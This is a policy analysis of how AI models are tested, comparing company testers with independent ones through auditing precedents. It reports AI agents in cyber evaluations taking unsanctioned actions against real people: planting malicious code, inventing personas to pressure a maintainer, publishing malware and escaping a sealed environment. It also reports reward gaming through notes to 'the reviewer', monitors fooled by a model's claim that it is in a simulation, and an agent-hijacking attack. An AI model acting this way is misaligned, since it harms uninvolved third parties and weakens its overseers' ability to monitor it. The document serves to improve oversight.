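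Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. But the on-site rechecks still hadn't started by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) from 3ie, which supported the study.

India's 2025 national rules provide for random allocation of auditors, according to Govindarajan's *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that plants can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. The government named the National Productivity Council to run the scheme only in March 2026, so it will be some time before the results can be judged.

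### How far the result carries over to AI

The experiment shows that auditors can become very unreliable when the companies they audit choose and pay them and almost nobody checks their work. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI, because Gujarat's auditors often made up readings and there is no public evidence that AI testers do this. Pressure on an AI tester is more likely to affect which tests it runs and how it words its conclusions.

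Rechecking is also harder in AI. In Gujarat, the auditor and the college measured the same pollutants at the same place with the same methods, and the law set a numerical limit. If one AI tester gets a model to complete 30% of a set of hacking tasks and another gets 60%, the first may have had less time or worse tools. A bonus for matching results could do harm, because testers would copy the usual method instead of looking for what it misses. Rechecks would work better on simpler questions, such as whether the tester ran the tests it reported and whether the transcripts support its scores.

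Random assignment needs enough qualified testers. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, and more of them volunteered than the new system needed. If only two groups can test a model for help with biological weapons, and one is ineligible because it recently worked for the company, the other must be chosen. Scarcity does make it harder for a company to replace a tester it dislikes. But Duflo and colleagues warn that in the United States, having only a few large firms in a market has not been enough to keep their reports reliable without a regulator.

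Gujarat's plants responded to honest audit reports because the regulator could shut the plants down. Most AI testers lack the backing of a regulator with similar power, though the European Commission could provide it.

### Financial auditing after Enron

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the energy company Enron as a warning. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for the company and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit and required audit firms to replace the partner in charge of a company's audit after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their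 auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

The evidence is most favourable for public oversight of auditors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied its effects using the fact that it reached different auditors and companies at different times. They found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once oversight had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This suggests that an overseer can make reports more credible even when companies choose and pay the auditors, though it doesn't show that auditors caught more errors.

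The evidence for partner rotation is weaker. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner brought a useful fresh look. The data covered 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory rotations from 2008 to 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor. Because every partner faced the five-year limit, the study can't show what would happen if partners could stay for 20 years. Rotation also leaves the audit with the same firm, which still wants to keep the client.

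The limits on auditors' other services are harder to judge, because they applied to all listed companies and arrived with several other reforms. Andersen's consulting for Enron is a good reason to have them, but we can't tell from a single scandal how much they improve ordinary audits. A similar rule for AI might prohibit arrangements like Accenture's with Anthropic.

### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

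Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, and Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that this affects ratings. In one, Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at the same agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

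In the second study, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is fairly direct evidence that fees influence ratings, although the researchers couldn't assign payment at random.

These studies show a problem with issuer payment but don't test a remedy. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay up front, and a later federal law restricted the other services agencies could sell to issuers. Neither reform stopped issuers from choosing their agency. Upfront payment prevents an issuer from withholding the fee for a rating it dislikes, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency. The Illinois audit law has the same limitation.

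### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025 that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at the time came to between $10 million and $50 million for a top company. The fund would also set minimum qualifications for assessors and give them a protected way to report interference.

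One objection is that competitors who pool money and agree on how to spend it may break antitrust law. To address this, Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The AI Safety Fund, an existing fund for safety research, began with a similar arrangement.

A harder problem is that companies could stop contributing if they disliked the findings. A pool reduces the damage, since a company that provides a fifth of the money can withdraw only that share. But the companies might act together. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, which could give the companies influence over who qualifies. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions.

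The fund also can't solve METR's main problem, getting access. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal deals with both problems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). It would legally require developers to give independent evaluators their most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and the government would fund the evaluators or arrange a pool.

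### Testers assigned by a third body

A fund, a regulator or a lottery could assign testers, whether or not the company pays them. This would directly address companies' shopping for a lenient tester, which a payment pool alone would not, because companies could still choose their testers.

A company could reasonably object to showing its most valuable secrets to an assigned group it doesn't trust. The group might also know little about the relevant danger, or spend its first weeks learning how the company's systems work.

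A well-designed scheme could meet most of these objections. Suppose eight groups are qualified to test for cyberattacks. The assigning body excludes two that recently worked for the company and one that a rival partly owns, then draws one of the other five at random. The company can object for specific reasons, such as poor security, but can't propose a replacement. The group keeps the job for three years, so it has time to learn the systems and doesn't lose its place after one harsh report.

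Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when getting to know a client is costly. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate after a set period. The research on audit partners gives little reason to make that period short, although replacing a whole organisation may have more effect than replacing one partner within it.

A lottery also limits the power of the assigning body, because an official who could choose freely might favour a friendly tester or punish an unpopular company. In Gujarat, the software makes the assignments, so neither the regulator nor the auditors have any say in who audits a plant.

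### Licensed private verifiers

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a different model, in which government sets safety standards, licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies decide whether to take part. Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 after passing the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 67 to 6 (votes from LegiScan's *CA SB813*).

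An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), would have given civil immunity for harms caused by a certified AI model. A company could therefore have chosen the private body whose approval protected it from lawsuits. Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

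The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for these verifiers and the procedures for suspending them. Using a verifier is voluntary, and verifiers may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the results. The criteria closely follow the EU Code's definition of independence, but they rule out only "operational or management dependence", not financial dependence. The agency must consider whether financial relationships affect a verifier's judgement, but a consultancy that earned 40% of its revenue from one provider might still qualify.

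Business groups had opposed a related bill, arguing that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked standards for audits and auditors' conduct. The Assembly committee concluded instead that the state needed a framework to decide who may audit and how. The committee's argument is better, because a profession can hardly develop accepted standards if lawmakers wait for those standards before acting.

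The objection about incentives is harder to answer. Verifiers who compete for customers can win business by being lenient. Gujarat's auditors did so even though the regulator could take away their licences, which is the safeguard usually cited in reply to this objection. SB 813 requires verifiers to report each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, but it doesn't require the agency to recheck any of their assessments. Without rechecks or regular inspections, the agency may not discover which verifiers are lenient.

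Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme, according to a press release from Fathom. The draft Great American AI Act would go further than California by requiring large developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months. Verifiers would get unredacted records and access to staff, and the federal licensing body would review their results and could revoke their licences. The developer would still choose its verifier. If the licensing body assigned verifiers and rechecked a sample of their work, the scheme would be much closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

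## What internal and outside testing each find, and what they cost

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI testing, so nobody has measured how accurate a company's own testers are compared with outsiders. The evidence comes from counts of published tests, individual findings, and accidents in 2026 when models under test attacked real computer systems.

### How common outside testing is

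*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, to the organisation behind it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, an average of roughly five per card, compared with two by outsiders. The same outside groups appear in different developers' cards, and some receive funding from the developers they help to evaluate. The count gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a month of red teaming and omits undisclosed tests.

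In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' arrangements with what the EU Code requires. Five of the developers reported outside tests, but the institute found no mention of any for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest access | Publication by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Snapshots from before release | Not listed | After company review |
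| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR and CAISI | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Two to three weeks | After company review, or freely for tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Black-box, filters off | Three to five weeks | Not listed |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over five weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not listed | Freely after release |

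Much of this comes from the companies' own survey answers. xAI reported the longest access but didn't name its testers, so readers can't judge whether they were competent. One company in an earlier Future of Life Institute survey (2025) also preferred not to name its testers. Google's outside testers chose their own methods, but Google's staff rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports. OpenAI's outside tests finished after its staff were already using GPT-5 widely.

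### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Internal testers can take a problem directly to the engineers who could fix it, while outside testers depend on the company to respond. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence that companies respond to outsiders' findings.

Researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of those (86%) the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from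 the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% of serious findings for which the Belfer Center study recorded no company response may include some that companies fixed. The study counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific fix and explicitly credited the finding. If a university reported a jailbreak in March, and in April the company retrained its filter and announced only "improved safeguards", the study would record no response. It also couldn't include findings that testers never published, and companies may have fixed some of the worst of those quickly and quietly. Still, the study shows that the public usually can't tell whether an outside test changed anything. Companies could change that with little effort by publishing a line or two about each finding.

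### What outsiders have found

The best documented fixes followed tests by the government institutes. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI expanded its work to include red teaming ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its user. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in a continuing programme not tied to one launch.

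CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, which let them take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Finding the attack took knowledge of ordinary software security and of language models, and few teams have both. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse, which led to changes in the product and its filters. At Anthropic, government testers found a jailbreak that worked across many requests, and the company redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

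Outside testers have also found weaknesses in a company's internal defences, as METR did when it attacked Anthropic's monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls METR's work the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

These cases show that skilled outsiders can find problems that a well-resourced company has missed, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. Companies have little reason to publicise outside tests that found nothing new, or problems that their own testers found first.

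### What outsiders can miss

Clear public cases of an outside tester understating a danger are rare, partly because testers who miss something usually don't know it. The best evidence is UK AISI's cyber test, which used two token budgets. A tester who could afford only the smaller budget would have reported a noticeably weaker attacker.

Faulty tests can have the same effect. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, a mistake in the instructions led the agent in some runs to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond what the exercise allowed. If a well-behaved agent gives up at that point, its failure doesn't measure its ability, and a tester who counts it as an ordinary failure understates the danger. More time would help testers catch such mistakes before reporting a score.

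### When tests reached real systems

Some agents in that exercise didn't give up, and in 10 of the 122 runs they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about a fifth of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could work as a human attacker would, and it had the developers' cyber filters turned off.

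In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. UK AISI acknowledged that it had not told the agents how they could use the internet, had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and had been too slow to reconsider a risk it had accepted with weaker models. A security alert came on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI says UK AISI told it about the incident on 3 August.

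Running tests in-house doesn't make them safe. OpenAI was running its own test that summer when its models escaped a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face. Several other accidents took place in an environment built by Irregular, the security firm that also tests for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected by mistake. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

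Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two and accepts that either could have checked the connection beforehand, watched the logs live or reviewed the records more thoroughly. It decided to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good way to improve its own procedures, but an agreement between a company and a tester should still specify who checks the connection, because here each could assume the other had done it.

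OpenAI's models also reached the internet through a misconfiguration at Irregular, and one of them exploited a real website. Meta disclosed a similar break-in and attributed it to a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website.

### How insiders and outsiders investigated

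Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. While collecting transcripts for METR's independent review, it found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Preparing for the outside review had exposed a gap in the internal one before METR examined anything. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

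Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from partway through the incident and given it clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They also studied the model's internal activity and searched training data going back to the Claude 4 series.

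Few outsiders could have done all that without Anthropic's help, so this is a strong example of what internal staff can find. But the July account was the more comfortable one for Anthropic, and the company's pre-release testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. METR's agreement for its own investigation runs for at least eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it had similarly asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident.

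### Tighter rules for outside testers

On 4 August OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, but did not yet set any rules. The review would cover how to identify high-risk tests, when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, how to isolate and monitor a test, when to stop it, and how quickly to report an incident. In November OpenAI published protocols for its four embedded assessors, which include an agreed scope of work and a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

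Anthropic's rules are more detailed. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a list of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks these testers to:

- run tests without internet access by default, and check the isolation before each evaluation
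- have the model try to escape the environment first, under close human supervision
- confirm that each task has a solution
- tell the model what it must not do, instead of describing what it supposedly can't do
- monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and stop any run that goes out of scope

Rules like these could also narrow scrutiny. UK AISI had allowed internet access for realism, and a sealed test may understate what an attacker with ordinary online tools could achieve. If a tester needs the company's agreement for internet access, the company gains influence over which dangers the tester can measure. A small university group may not be able to afford live monitoring. Pauses also use up scarce testing time. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. On 31 August, a day before it released Claude Mythos 5.1, it announced that outside evaluations had resumed.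 The pause may have left outside testers less time with that model.

Outsiders have some reason to be suspicious of OpenAI in particular. Mowshowitz points out that the company presented its November agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access.

The counterargument is that these rules restrict what a model can reach but leave testers free to draw their own conclusions. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had never agreed to take part in a safety test. UK AISI, which has no product to protect, is adopting much the same controls for itself, and Anthropic follows its own list internally. The argument seems right for isolation and monitoring but is less convincing for decisions about internet access, because a company could refuse a realistic test for fear of the result. Testers should therefore be free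 to publish what they asked for and what the company refused, as Transluce can under its agreement with OpenAI.

### What automated red teaming changes

Automated red teaming uses software, often another language model, to write attacks, send them and score the results. It makes rare failures much easier to find. The three incidents that Anthropic initially identified came from six runs out of 141,006, so a person making 100 attempts by hand would almost certainly have found none. But each additional run of a hacking test also creates another chance for an accident.

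Automation probably helps companies more than outsiders for now. Anthropic already has unreleased models attack its own test environments to find weaknesses, and it can run them as often as its computers allow. In the 2025 comparison, Google's and xAI's outside testers could send more requests than ordinary customers, but their requests were still capped. The caps mainly affect testers whose software could send a million requests, rather than those typing prompts by hand. An outsider who wants to match a company's automated testing therefore needs a large allowance of requests as well as time.

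Automated checks also make mistakes that people have to catch. Anthropic's automated search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. The company also found that new monitors it tried out, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. A model and a monitor built by the same company may share blind spots, which is a good reason to let outsiders bring their own tools.

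### Choosing between them

| | Company staff | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | From the start of training | Usually the last weeks before release, unless embedded |
| Knowledge of the model | Training records, internals, past failures | Whatever the company shares |
| Specialist expertise | Strongest on the company's own systems | Secret government knowledge, rare languages, unusual skills |
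| Time | Months | Often one to five weeks |
| Cost | Salaries and computing | Fees or donations, plus the company's time and possibly a delay |
| Secrecy | Few extra people see secrets | More people and systems to protect |
| Incentives | Pressure to release | Hope of more work, access or attention |
| Credibility | Weak without an outside check | Stronger if the terms are public |

Early access to a model can matter more than a tester's skill. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that the model was gaming its rewards, and undid three days of training. A tester who arrived a few weeks before release would have seen only the repaired model.

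Outside testers are more numerous and varied than internal ones. *FLARE-AI* adds that they can respond quickly to new problems. This is true of researchers who test released models, but hardly of a group that must first negotiate a contract.

Little is public about what any single evaluation costs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes evaluations as demanding in time and resources, and notes that companies largely control who pays for them. Donations have filled some of the funding gap, but Koivula and Tlaie call that support unpredictable and insufficient. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, for example, took six people four months, or two person-years of work, not counting computing and the time of OpenAI's own staff.

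Delay can cost the company far more than the evaluator's fee. Suppose a new model would bring in $5 million a day, and two years of an evaluator's work costs $1 million. Holding the model back for 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, would postpone $140 million in sales. The company would then have much more reason to shorten the test than to negotiate a lower fee. It can avoid most of the delay by letting outside testers start during training, or by running a continuing programme like UK AISI's, so that they already know its systems when a new model arrives.

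A company's own staff should do most of the early and repetitive testing, because they can start sooner and run far more tests. Outside testing is most valuable where the release depends on a claim the company would like to be true. For example, if a company would release a model only because a filter blocks help with biological weapons, it should have outsiders attack that filter, with enough time to fail, change their methods and try again. Having outsiders rerun a standard benchmark would cost less but would barely test whether the filter works.
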